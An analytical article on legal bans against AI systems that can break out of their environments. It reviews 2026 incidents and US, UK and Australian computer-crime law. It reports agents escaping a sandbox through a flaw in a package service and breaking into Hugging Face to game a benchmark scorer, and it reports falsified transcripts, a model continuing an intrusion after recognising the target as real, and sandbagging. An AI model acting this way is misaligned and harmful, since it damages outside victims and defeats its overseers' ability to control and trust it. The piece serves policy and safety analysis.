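# Legal bans on AI systems that can break out of their environment

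## AI break-outs and the idea of a legal ban

An AI break-out happens when an AI system reaches computers, accounts or data beyond those its operator gave it, without authorization. In 2026, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into real companies' systems this way during tests of their hacking skill. The incidents have prompted bills. Some campaigners and legislators want a capability ban, a law that forbids a system because of what it can do, even if it has never done it. They also want to forbid developers from deliberately building the ability to break out.

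### Environments, sandboxes and break-outs

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a scaffold, the software and tools around it, carries out what it writes, such as by running a program, opening a file or loading a web page. The agent's environment is the set of computers, files, networks and accounts that its operator has given it. This might be one account for an agent that keeps someone's calendar, or a whole virtual computer for an agent that writes software.

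A sandbox is an environment closed off from other systems so that what runs inside cannot affect them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, with limits on what code a model can run and, for some tasks, no internet access. The isolation is often incomplete because agents need resources from outside. Most software depends on ready-made components called packages, so OpenAI let sandboxed agents fetch packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. The isolation therefore depended on the security of that service.

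An agent can break out by defeating a working barrier or by going through a gap that somebody left by mistake. The owner of the outside system suffers an intrusion either way, but only the first kind of break-out shows that the agent can beat a sandbox.

Arguments about a ban also tend to confuse capability, propensity and the act. Capability is what a system can do when its operators try to get the best performance out of it. Propensity is how often it does something without being told to. The act is a specific event in which a particular system reached a particular machine. A highly capable model may almost never use its capability, and a model of modest ability can do real damage if someone leaves a system unsecured. Developers usually measure hacking capability with some of the normal safeguards removed, since they learn little about a model's ability if it refuses to hack. In the 2026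 incidents, OpenAI's models ran with reduced refusals and without the filters that block risky hacking requests in its products. Anthropic's models also ran without the usual filters and monitoring, but they kept their safety training.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been running in a sandbox with no direct internet access, where they were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The sandbox was a working barrier, but the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw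 in the package service.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, stole credentials, and gained access to four private code repositories and administrator-level access to a connected cluster of computers. They went from a foothold on one server to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to the test or a related one. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the matter to the police.

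Hugging Face was one of several outsiders affected. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and by OpenAI's count they used credentials found on the open internet to enter four accounts on four outside services. By July 19 they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which finally set off the alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion.

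OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which nobody had asked them to carry out. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as mainly looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they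 could fool it. On both accounts, the agents broke into a company to get a better test score. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised but carried on, and a few refused to take part.

OpenAI afterwards measured propensity separately. It tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the scaffold and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get. These change the model's behavior but not its underlying skill, so this is about as clean a separation of propensity from capability as anyone has published, though the result is preliminary and comes from the developer itself. A hundredfold drop could still leave some attackers, because the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, as Wijk and colleagues report. Dividing the 700 attackers by a hundred leaves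 seven. This estimate is crude, because the agents recruited one another and a smaller group might never have formed, but a single agent started the main message board.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers, supplied the test environments. The task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access and could reach the internet without defeating any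 barrier.

The worst case involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. In four separate runs, the model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. Its reasoning eventually identified the system as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to reach further into its infrastructure. The third model, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

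Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (roughly, a model not acting as its developer intends). This interpretation is convenient for Anthropic, but the open internet path supports it. It fits the third case better than the first, in which the model had the relevant evidence and continued. A later, much larger search brought the count to four, all in the same partner's evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

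Meta's case followed in August. A Meta spokesperson, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026), said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the Muse Spark model internet access and that the model had exploited a security vulnerability at another company. Citing an unnamed source, Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed that company's internal systems. Google, the last of the four to come forward, confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, again in a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report that Willison (2026) excerpts.

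Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was open by mistake and that some models took offensive action in the real world, but it told the press that this was not a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular is right about the term, because a model that finds internet access already open has not escaped from anything. Semafor also lists OpenAI among the developers whose models compromised outsiders during Irregular's tests. This must be separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own research environment. The public record therefore contains one large case of a defeated barrier and a number of cases in which the barrier was missing. That number is unclear because Irregular, as The Record noted, has given no total.

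### Why some people want the law to act first

Part of the case for a ban is that the victims often had no chance to protect themselves. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, even though the earliest of the incidents dated from April. A law enforced only after a victim complained would have taken a long time to apply in such cases.

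OpenAI's own chronology shows that it noticed the break-outs late, or noticed and carried on. Agents first reached the internet through the package service on May 26, and an internal team saw signs of it around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 the company found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It took the service offline, closed the holes it knew about, and resumed testing on July 7. The next day the agents got out again by a new route. Axios reported the missed signals under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). To supporters of a ban, they show what happens when the people who want the results decide whether to continue.

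Punishment after the fact also fits these cases badly, because it usually depends on finding a guilty person. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But Schneier, a security technologist, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main American computer-crime statute.

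OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to match its agents' capabilities soon. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so no authority could recall one after an accident. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, said it might be the last.

People who would rather regulate containment can cite the same record. Checking the internet connection beforehand might well have prevented Anthropic's incidents without making the models less capable. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. I would put more weight on the first point, because OpenAI's claim is about a system tuned with hindsight. OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox that failed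 in July. The main question is whether containment can keep pace with models that find unknown flaws, and one failed sandbox does not settle it.

### Four choices in drafting a ban

A ban could forbid training a model that is able to break out, possessing one, or running one without adequate protection, and its drafters have to decide which. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that applied only at the point of sale or publication would not have covered it. The drafters also have to decide whether the ban depends on what one agent can do alone or on what several can do together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, so a model could pass a test of a single agent even if many copies of it would be dangerous together.

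Getting out of a sandbox and getting into someone else's computer are also different skills. Anthropic's models showed only the second, using basic methods. A ban on defeating sandboxes might leave those models lawful, while a ban on the ability to gain unauthorised access would cover them but also a lot of software that defenders want. Hugging Face had a similar problem on a smaller scale while responding to an attack. The commercial models it first tried to use for analysing the attack blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model instead.

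A ban on intentionally developing AI systems that can break out would depend on what the developer was trying to build. OpenAI says that it trained its prototype for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things, and break-outs were not the aim. Yet the training process sometimes rewarded agents for probing the infrastructure around them, and the probing increased. A ban limited to deliberate development would probably not cover this. Ignoring intention would close that gap, but it would also mean that a developer who discovered the ability by accident had broken the law, which would give developers a reason not to look for it.

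Enforcing a ban would also require proof that a model has the capability. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute already measure how well models sustain long cyber operations, but a serious test needs a strong model with reduced safeguards and a realistic target, which is roughly how the 2026 incidents began. The test records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These findings may concern different records, so a court would need to know which kind it had been given.

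A ban would also need an enforcer, and so far the developers have mostly investigated themselves. The outside team at OpenAI had six days on site under terms agreed with the company, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what the team published. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents defying their users, faking results or breaking out of test environments, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Even a regulator with full access to domestic developers would have no power over foreign ones. Schneier says the Hugging Face attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

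## What computer-crime law already forbids

A capability ban would add to the laws most countries already have against breaking into computers. The two most relevant to the 2026 incidents are the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress put into roughly its present form in 1986, and Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, pointed out that a human who did to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony, which is a fair reading of the American law. But both laws punish people for what they intended and knew, and the people in charge of an AI system may have neither intended nor known about a break-out that nobody ordered.

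### Breaking in under American law

The American provision that best fits a break-out applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. The definition of "protected computer" in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* is broad, covering any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including some outside the United States. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000 or the intruder acted for commercial gain.

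The first element of the crime is a person, which the statute defines with a list of individuals, firms, corporations and government bodies that ends with "legal or other entity". A court would have to read those last words very broadly to include a program, which owns nothing and cannot go to prison. The realistic defendants are therefore the developer and its staff. American companies are liable for crimes that their employees and agents commit in the course of their work, but a software agent is not an agent under that rule, which means someone who acts for the company and can form an intention on its behalf.

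A prosecutor could instead treat the AI system as a tool and argue that whoever launched it accessed the computers. An old case supports holding a person guilty of what software does after he releases it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many of the computers it reached. He argued that he had not meant to damage anything. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required him to intend the access, not the damage, and he had designed the program to get into computers he had no right to use.

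Morris wanted his program to break in, though. The staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted their agents to hack something, but they meant test machines that the companies or their contractors controlled, and hacking those is lawful. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, as when someone shoots at one person and hits a bystander. That works only if the intended act was itself a crime, so it does not apply here.

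When Congress wrote "intentionally" into the statute in 1986, the Senate committee responsible explained that it wanted to exclude inadvertent and careless access. The statute also has an offence of recklessly causing damage, and a neighbouring offence that requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but both apply only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". A developer that ran a dangerous agent with weak containment, without intending it to get into anyone's computer, therefore falls outside all of these offences.

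The remaining element is authorisation, and the leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. Ronald Mann, in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, calls the decision the Supreme Court's first serious look at the statute. The Court rejected the government's argument that Van Buren had exceeded his authorised access by searching for an improper purpose. As Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long Running Circuit Split over CFAA* (2021) explains, a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, whatever his motive. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*).

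In most of the 2026 incidents, the gates, in *Van Buren*'s terms, were plainly down. Hugging Face had not opened its production servers to OpenAI, and a leaked password does not open an account to everyone. Cases where the agent already has a login are harder. Suppose a customer gives an agent a password to a whole file store but tells it to touch only one folder. If the agent reads the rest, the customer may well call it a break-out, but under *Van Buren* the gate was up because the password opened every folder, and the instruction only limited use. The Court also did not settle what counts as a gate. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the opinion leaves open how a wrongdoer must get around one, which matters for websites whose only barrier to bots is a ban in their terms of service.

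Who controls access to a system matters for any ban on defeating sandboxes. When OpenAI's agents took over one of its own research clusters, there was no outside victim, because OpenAI decides who may use that cluster. Intrusion law therefore does little about such a takeover. Even if an agent defeated the best sandbox in the world, nobody would have committed an intrusion offence as long as the agent stayed on its developer's machines.

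Victims can also sue under the American statute on several grounds, including a loss of at least $5,000. Hugging Face's spending on forensic specialists and rebuilt machines is the kind of cost the statute counts as loss. But the defendant must have violated the statute, which requires intention, and the same subsection rules out claims for negligent software design. A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law, but American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract.

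### Breaking in under British law

Section 1 of the British Act makes it easier to identify the offender. A person commits the offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Wilson (2019), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, stresses that the crime is causing the function and that nobody need obtain access. Whoever starts an agent causes a computer to perform a function. The intent does not have to concern any particular computer or data, so an operator who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty, even though the agent picks the targets.

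If an AI system breaks out without being ordered to, the operator's criminal liability depends almost entirely on their state of mind when they started it. English courts allow a jury to find intention where the defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain, even if he did not want it. Before July 2026, it would have been hard to say that anyone at OpenAI foresaw an attack on Hugging Face as virtually certain.

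The Act's more serious offences cover recklessness as well as intent. Section 3 applies to unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one, and carries up to ten years in prison. Section 3ZA applies to unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. It carries up to 14 years, or life if the act causes or risks serious harm to life, health or national security. Under both sections, doing an act includes causing it to be done, so a person who acts through software can still be guilty. But both require the person to know at the time that the act is unauthorised. If an agent shut down a hospital network without being instructed to, a developer who had ignored every warning about the agent would not be guilty under section 3ZA without knowing of the unauthorised act itself.

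British law treats more kinds of access as unauthorised than American law does. The test is whether the person entitled to control the data has consented to "access of the kind in question". In *Allison* (1999), an American Express employee was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her but had opened others. The House of Lords held that her general permission to use the system did not cover them. An agent that opens files outside its one permitted folder seems much closer to her case than to Van Buren's.

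Wilson criticises this breadth, arguing that section 1 now turns breaches of contract into crimes because owners define authorisation through terms of service and internal policies. *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a submission by the digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, gives the example of someone who shares a streaming password with a relative against the service's terms. AI agents make the problem more pressing, since an ordinary web-browsing agent may visit many sites whose terms forbid automated visitors. If a ban borrowed this definition of unauthorised access, nearly every agent that can use a browser would have the forbidden capability.

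### What changes once the operator knows

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack but continued testing. According to the public record, its staff knew by then that agents were reaching the internet and attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This is good evidence that they knew of a risk, but weaker evidence that anyone knew of an intrusion into someone else's computer.

Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. Such a note in a human hacker's diary would be strong evidence that the hacker knew this, but in an agent's log it doesn't prove that any person knew unless someone was reading the log at the time. This gives developers an incentive to monitor their agents less closely, because monitoring creates evidence of knowledge, although it also makes an intrusion easier to stop.

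An operator who saw an agent inside a stranger's server and let it continue would face greater legal risk. English law has punished similar inaction. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of James Miller, who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. Because he had accidentally created the danger, he had a duty to act once he noticed it. A prosecutor could argue the same about a running agent, but nobody has tested that argument on a computer offence that requires knowledge at the moment the defendant causes a computer to perform a function.

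### Laws against making hacking tools

Intrusion offences cover unauthorised access to computers, whereas a ban on intentionally developing AI systems that can break out of their environment would apply earlier, while the system is being developed. The closest existing model for such a ban is the offence of making or supplying hacking tools.

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, set the pattern. Under Article 6, states are to criminalise the production, sale, import or distribution of a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for committing the treaty's offences of illegal access, interception and interference. The offender must act intentionally and without right, and must intend the device to be used for such an offence. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They thought an offence limited to devices made exclusively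 for crime would be almost impossible to prove, while one covering everything a criminal might use would catch lawful products. The word was meant to exclude most dual-use tools, and a separate paragraph protects work done for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. States may opt out of much of the article, but not the part on selling or distributing passwords and access codes.

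Article 11 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime copies this closely, with the same "designed or adapted primarily" test and the same protection for authorised testing. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025, though signing alone does not oblige a state to create the offence. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies or otherwise joins it, and in early 2026 it was still far short of forty.

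Britain's version, section 3A, leaves out the "primarily" test and looks to the mind of the person involved. It has three branches:

- making, adapting or supplying an article while intending someone to use it for a computer offence;
- supplying an article in the belief that someone is likely to use it for one;
- obtaining an article to commit such an offence or to supply it for that purpose.

An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form", which would cover a model's trained parameters. The maximum sentence is two years.

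Germany's section 202c, introduced in 2007, punishes people who prepare a computer-intrusion offence by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit one. It alarmed German security professionals, some of whom took their tools offline or moved them abroad. A security company's manager and a university lecturer were among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the Court declined to hear the complaints because it read the offence as not covering their work. A program falls under the section only if someone developed or altered it with the aim of committing such crimes, and that aim must show outwardly, for instance in the program's design or marketing. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. Someone who uses real malware in an authorised test lacks the intention to prepare an offence.

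The United States computer-crime statute has no equally general offence. Its nearest provision covers only trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud.

### Could a general-purpose model be a hacking tool?

An ordinary frontier model is almost certainly not a prohibited tool under the Budapest, UN and German tests. Its developers build it to write, program, answer questions and do many other things, so crime is not its primary purpose. Better hacking skill does not change this. Even a model that is very good at hacking could remain outside the German offence, because the Court rejected suitability for crime as the test. Export controls on intrusion software, by contrast, start from what the software does.

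Someone who took an open-weight model, trained away its refusals, tuned it on break-ins and advertised it to criminals would have adapted it primarily for crime. The advertisement would provide the outward sign of purpose that the German court required. Someone else's changes would not make the original developer guilty.

Specialist security models fall between these cases. A developer may train one on thousands of exploitation tasks and openly intend it to break into computers, but only those whose owners have agreed. Article 6 expressly protects this. It would also protect most of the deliberate hacking training that a ban's supporters want to stop, because developers can usually describe that training as research, testing or defence, often truthfully.

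The British rule on supply requires no criminal aim, only a belief that someone is likely to use the article for an offence. Several developers have warned publicly that criminals will exploit capable models, so a prosecutor might argue that publishing the weights of such a model is already a crime. Whether it is depends on what "likely" refers to. It could mean that at least one of the people who download the model will misuse it, which is true of almost any popular model, or that a particular copy will probably be used for a crime, which is false of a model with many lawful users. The second reading is more plausible, since the first would also make it a crime to supply ordinary network scanners, but the text of the law does not settle the question.

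Open Rights Group objects to section 3A because security software can be used for both good and bad ends. It wants the law to require prosecutors to prove malicious intent. The objection is strongest against the rule on supply, because the Act already requires that a tool's maker intend its use in an offence. A test that the computer's owner has agreed to is not an offence, so the group's broader claim that the Act criminalises penetration testing (a simulated attack to check security) is true of uninvited testing but overstated for commissioned work.

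Lawmakers could still borrow from the German approach to tool offences, which shows how a court might infer a developer's aim from the design of the product and how the company presents it. For an AI system, the evidence could include the training tasks, the behaviour that training rewarded and the internal plans. But the tool offences apply only if the aim was crime, while a ban on intentional development would apply whenever a developer meant the system to be able to break out of its environment. A developer could therefore violate the ban even if all its customers were lawful.

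### The Medicare breach

No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged anyone over the 2026 break-outs, and no victim is known to have sued. Australia came closest to officially raising the legal question, after an OpenAI agent entered a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents that the government tabled in parliament. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found it could send commands to the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created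 a small test file.

OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach's impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

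Ministers were angrier about how OpenAI notified the government than about the harm. Australia learned of the intrusion into its own computers from the company responsible, almost three months late. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but did not email the agency that runs the portal until September 10, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security team read the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

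Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and a taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That explanation does not address whether a crime occurred. The same article states that the agent broke no current law, but this is the article's own wording, not an official opinion. The government published only the recommendations from its review, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so any legal view the review reached is not public.

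The offence would probably have been hard to prove anyway. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI says that it did not intend its models' actions and that it learned of them in August. Without evidence to contradict that, a prosecutor could have clearly shown an intrusion, but not that any person had the required intent and knowledge.

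In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of misbehaviour and cyber incidents involving AI systems. Another is to look at options for criminal penalties, including an offence of "failure to prevent". The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes criminal-law reform as only under consideration, though some reports present the offence as settled. The government has made a firmer promise to create a regulator that could evaluate models and impose "significant penalties" (quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), with legislation to follow in 2027.

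A failure-to-prevent offence would directly address the missing element. Britain already has one for bribery. A company is guilty if someone associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, whether or not its directors knew, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar law for AI break-outs could punish a developer whose poor precautions let its agent get into someone's computer, and spare one that had taken proper care. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, described the aim when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. The bribery model would need adapting, because it depends on a person committing the underlying crime. An Australian law would have to define the underlying event by what the AI system did.

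Reporting may be the less contentious half of the plan. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently choose whether to do so. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) adds that OpenAI told New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, which the company credits to its new real-time monitoring. That shows faster notice is feasible, at least for a company already under heavy scrutiny.

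### Britain's plan to protect security researchers

British reform, by contrast, has been moving towards protecting people who look for security flaws. The Home Office's *Review of the Computer Misuse Act 1990* (2023) recorded complaints that the Act criminalises legitimate security work. The department did not add a defence at the time because it wanted system owners to keep the right to decide who gets in, and it feared that a defence would protect criminals and companies that hack their attackers back. Respondents had also asked whether the law dealt adequately with AI and had proposed an offence of failing to prevent cybercrime, so Australia's idea is not entirely new.

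In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards, and the government announced the reform in the 2026 King's Speech. Sources briefed on the details told The Record, for *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. They would also have to do the work personally, be British nationals and hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people have, or roughly 0.4% of the workforce.

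Critics say that this leaves most researchers in the same legal position as now. Owners usually want proof of a flaw before they act, so a rule against confirming one makes a researcher's report much less useful. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objects that tying the defence to professional credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Industry representatives add that the United States, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium have less restrictive rules and have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals. The Home Office replies that it is still refining the proposal and has to balance research against national security.

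The plan does not address AI agents, though they increasingly do this work. A researcher who must test personally may lose the defence by handing the scan to an agent. A capability ban would face the same drafting problem. Exempting only a short list of approved defenders would leave out many of the people who find flaws, while almost any developer could use an exemption open to anyone who claims to be doing research.

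### What is already criminal and what is not

The table below applies the American and British offences to conduct that a ban might target. It assumes that each case has the connection to the country that the law requires.

| Conduct | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering an agent to enter someone else's computer without permission | Criminal | Criminal |
| Seeing an agent inside someone else's computer and letting it continue | Arguable, untested | Arguable, untested |
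| Running an agent carelessly, so that it breaks in without orders | No intrusion offence; a negligence claim is possible | No intrusion offence |
| Letting an agent escape its sandbox into the developer's own network | No intrusion offence | No intrusion offence |
| Making a program for use in break-ins | No general tool offence; may be part of an attempt or conspiracy | Criminal |
| Publishing a model in the belief that criminals are likely to use it | No general tool offence | Possibly criminal, untested |
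| Training a model that can break in, for research or defence | Lawful under computer-crime law | Lawful under computer-crime law |

The third and last rows cover most of what the 2026 incidents revealed, and they call for different laws. Legislators could address careless operation by adding a duty to contain agents, or an offence of failing to prevent intrusions, and developers could still build the same models. Only a capability ban would cover the last row. Such a ban would have to drop the requirement of criminal purpose, which every hacking-tool law described here uses in some form to distinguish an attacker's work from a defender's.

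## The bans that have been proposed

Three proposals would forbid some AI development whatever the developer's purpose. Two come from the campaign group ControlAI. Its 2024 policy plan would forbid any AI capable of breaking out of its environment, and its draft British Act would make it a crime to train an AI system to get better at hacking. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the third in the US Congress in September 2026. All three mainly target superintelligence, roughly an AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and treat the ability to break into computers as one of the dangers on the way to it. Other bills in Congress, such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, deal with containment and shutdown instead.

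### ControlAI's plan of 2024

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) claims that nobody knows how to control an AI vastly more powerful than people, so building one would risk human extinction. It proposes a plan in three phases. First, countries would pass laws and set up institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Next, international bodies would keep those rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. Finally, scientists would use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and build powerful AI that stays under human control. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, ControlAI's founder, presented the plan as a way for humanity to survive superintelligence.

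This account of the plan rests on ControlAI's executive summary and on a list of its safety conditions by a critic, the blogger starship006 (2024). There are four conditions:

- no AI improves other AIs;
- no AI is capable of breaking out of its environment;
- no AI is unbounded, meaning roughly that nobody can reliably say in advance what it will be unable to do;
- no AI is generally intelligent enough to reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

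The break-out condition helps make the other conditions enforceable. A government can limit what an AI system does only if it knows which computers the system runs on, and a system that can move to a stranger's server could escape any limit that depends on supervision.

As listed, the condition bans the capability itself. It applies even to a model that has never left its sandbox, whether the developer built the ability on purpose or it emerged in training. That follows from the plan's aim, because an escaped AI is equally dangerous either way. But lawmakers would still have to decide whom to punish when a forbidden ability appears by accident.

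Starship006 objected that the conditions are costly and that meeting them would require unpopular measures. A commenter on ControlAI's announcement objected to one condition, the ban on AIs improving AIs, arguing that it would address few extra threats and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The commenter preferred a version based on the other three conditions, with more emphasis on reacting to dangers as they appear.

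The break-out condition thus held up fairly well against this early criticism, but in October 2024 it would have banned few of the AI systems then on sale. After the incidents of 2026, it would cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, at least if getting into an outsider's computer counts as breaking out.

In June 2025 the research group Apart Research ran an event where participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. One entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), concluded that even its own recommendations would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer credited it with identifying that models might deliberately underperform in tests, known as sandbagging, and that states had too little incentive to join the plan's treaty system. Sandbagging is a particular problem for a break-out ban because tests are the main evidence against a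 model that has never broken out.

### A British offence of training an AI to hack

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would turn much of this thinking into criminal law. It is laid out like a real bill, including the opening formula in the King's name, but it lacks the bill number and sponsoring member's name that Parliament prints on a bill once a member has introduced it.

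Section 3 defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, get around or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The system does not have to be smarter than people, so a model that could disable police and military networks might qualify even if it were mediocre at everything else.

The draft also restricts what it calls precursors, so that the law applies before anyone has built such a system. Section 5 names four precursor skills: cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. It defines the cyberattack skill as the "capability to independently gain unauthorised access to information systems, networks or digital infrastructure". A system acts independently if people do little more than supply resources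 or follow its instructions. The definition therefore covers OpenAI's agents, which worked out for themselves how to get into Hugging Face, but not a tool that a human hacker steers through each important step.

The wording concerns access rather than escape, so it covers Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. But the draft does not define "unauthorised", so a court might adopt the Computer Misuse Act's broad meaning, which could extend the ban to ordinary browsing agents.

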